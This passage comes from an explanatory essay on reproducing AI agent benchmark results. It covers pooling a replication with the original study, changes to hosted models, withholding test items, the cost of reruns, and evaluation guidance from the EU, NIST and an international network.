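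The report's claim was about A's lead over B, so the second team should run B as well. Suppose B scores 56.5% on the new tasks, which puts A ahead by 3.0 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 6.3. The leads in the two studies differ by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 2.4, so the studies agree about as well as studies of this size can. It would be a mistake to call the second study a failed replication because its result isn't significant. Together, the studies put A's lead at 3.5 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.8, which makes the case for A stronger than it was after the first study.

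Combining the studies is fair only if both teams would have published whatever they found. If the first team would have reported only a significant lead, the second study alone gives the better estimate.

### When a full release is impossible

Companies withdraw hosted models and sometimes change them without renaming them. If the evaluator saved every patch the agent wrote, other teams can still re-score the old results, but they can't rerun the agent with the original model. It helps to also run a model with downloadable weights through the same harness and release those results. A team that later reproduces the downloadable model's score knows that its copy of the harness works. If the hosted model's score has still changed, the cause is probably the company's service.

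The evaluator can check for changes during the study by running A on the 60 development tasks before and after the main runs. With five runs each time, this check would reliably detect only a change of about 6.5 points or more, so it is better at detecting a broken service than a small update.

The same model can also perform differently from one provider to another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several possible causes, including compressed weights and bugs in the software that runs the model. It advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible, but an evaluator who looks for bugs only when the score is lower than the developer's and stops once the two match will tend to confirm the developer's result. Evaluators should investigate scores that look too high just as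 carefully and keep a record of each fix.

Publishing the test items lets others check them, but future models may then train on them. ISED suggests withholding some items, but says this would reduce contamination substantially only if a large proportion were withheld, partly because developers can generate new training data from the released items. It leaves open how much to withhold. An evaluator who keeps the items secret can still publish the results for each item under a code number. Other researchers can then make paired comparisons and recalculate the intervals, though an auditor still has to check the items themselves.

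Some material is too dangerous to publish, such as questions about making weapons or prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get sensitive details under controls, and the developer may need a full account of the weaknesses to fix them. The evaluator can withhold a hazardous dataset and publish how they built and validated it, with some harmless invented examples. Outsiders can then judge the method, but they have to take the score on trust unless one of the trusted bodies repeats the evaluation and says so publicly.

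Cost is a more ordinary obstacle. IBM Research reports an estimate that reproducing the results in Every Eval Ever would cost up to $370,000, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs. Re-scoring is much cheaper because it needs no calls to a model. A partial rerun can also be good value. Five runs of A on a random 100 of the 400 tasks would cost $600 instead of $2,400. Because the evaluator released the result of every attempt, the second team could compare its scores with A's earlier results on the same 100 tasks, with a standard error of 1.8 points. This comparison could detect a drop of about 5 points, but not the 2.5-point drop in the example.

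### What official guidance asks for

The most demanding requirements come from the European Union. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to the most advanced models. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, its Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It also requires independent external evaluators. Kris Yotam's wiki, in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two exemptions, one for developers that can show their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies and one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

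The Code has been final since July 2025, but it is voluntary, according to its chairs' statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The AI Act behind it is binding, and the European Commission (2025) says developers can rely on the chapter to meet the Act's obligations for models with systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories send their reports to the EU's AI Office, so the reproducibility requirement doesn't guarantee that outside researchers will get the files.

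In the United States, NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents, advises evaluators to document their settings, track their results, share details and data, and qualify their claims. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, it also suggests reporting results for each item as well as averages, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft for voluntary use, with comments due by 31 March 2026. NIST does not seem to have issued a final version by early December. The international network's guidance still linked to the draft in July, and no final version appears among NIST's recent announcements, although that list is incomplete.

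UK AISI (2026) describes the international network's own guidance as the network's first completed best practice document, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates it to 24 July 2026 in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Besides the logs and settings, the guidance recommends version numbers that distinguish design changes from bug fixes, so that readers can trace a score to the exact version of the evaluation that produced it. Nobody enforces this advice, and it formally excludes evaluations of agents such as A and B, though the guidance notes that many of its practices also apply to them.
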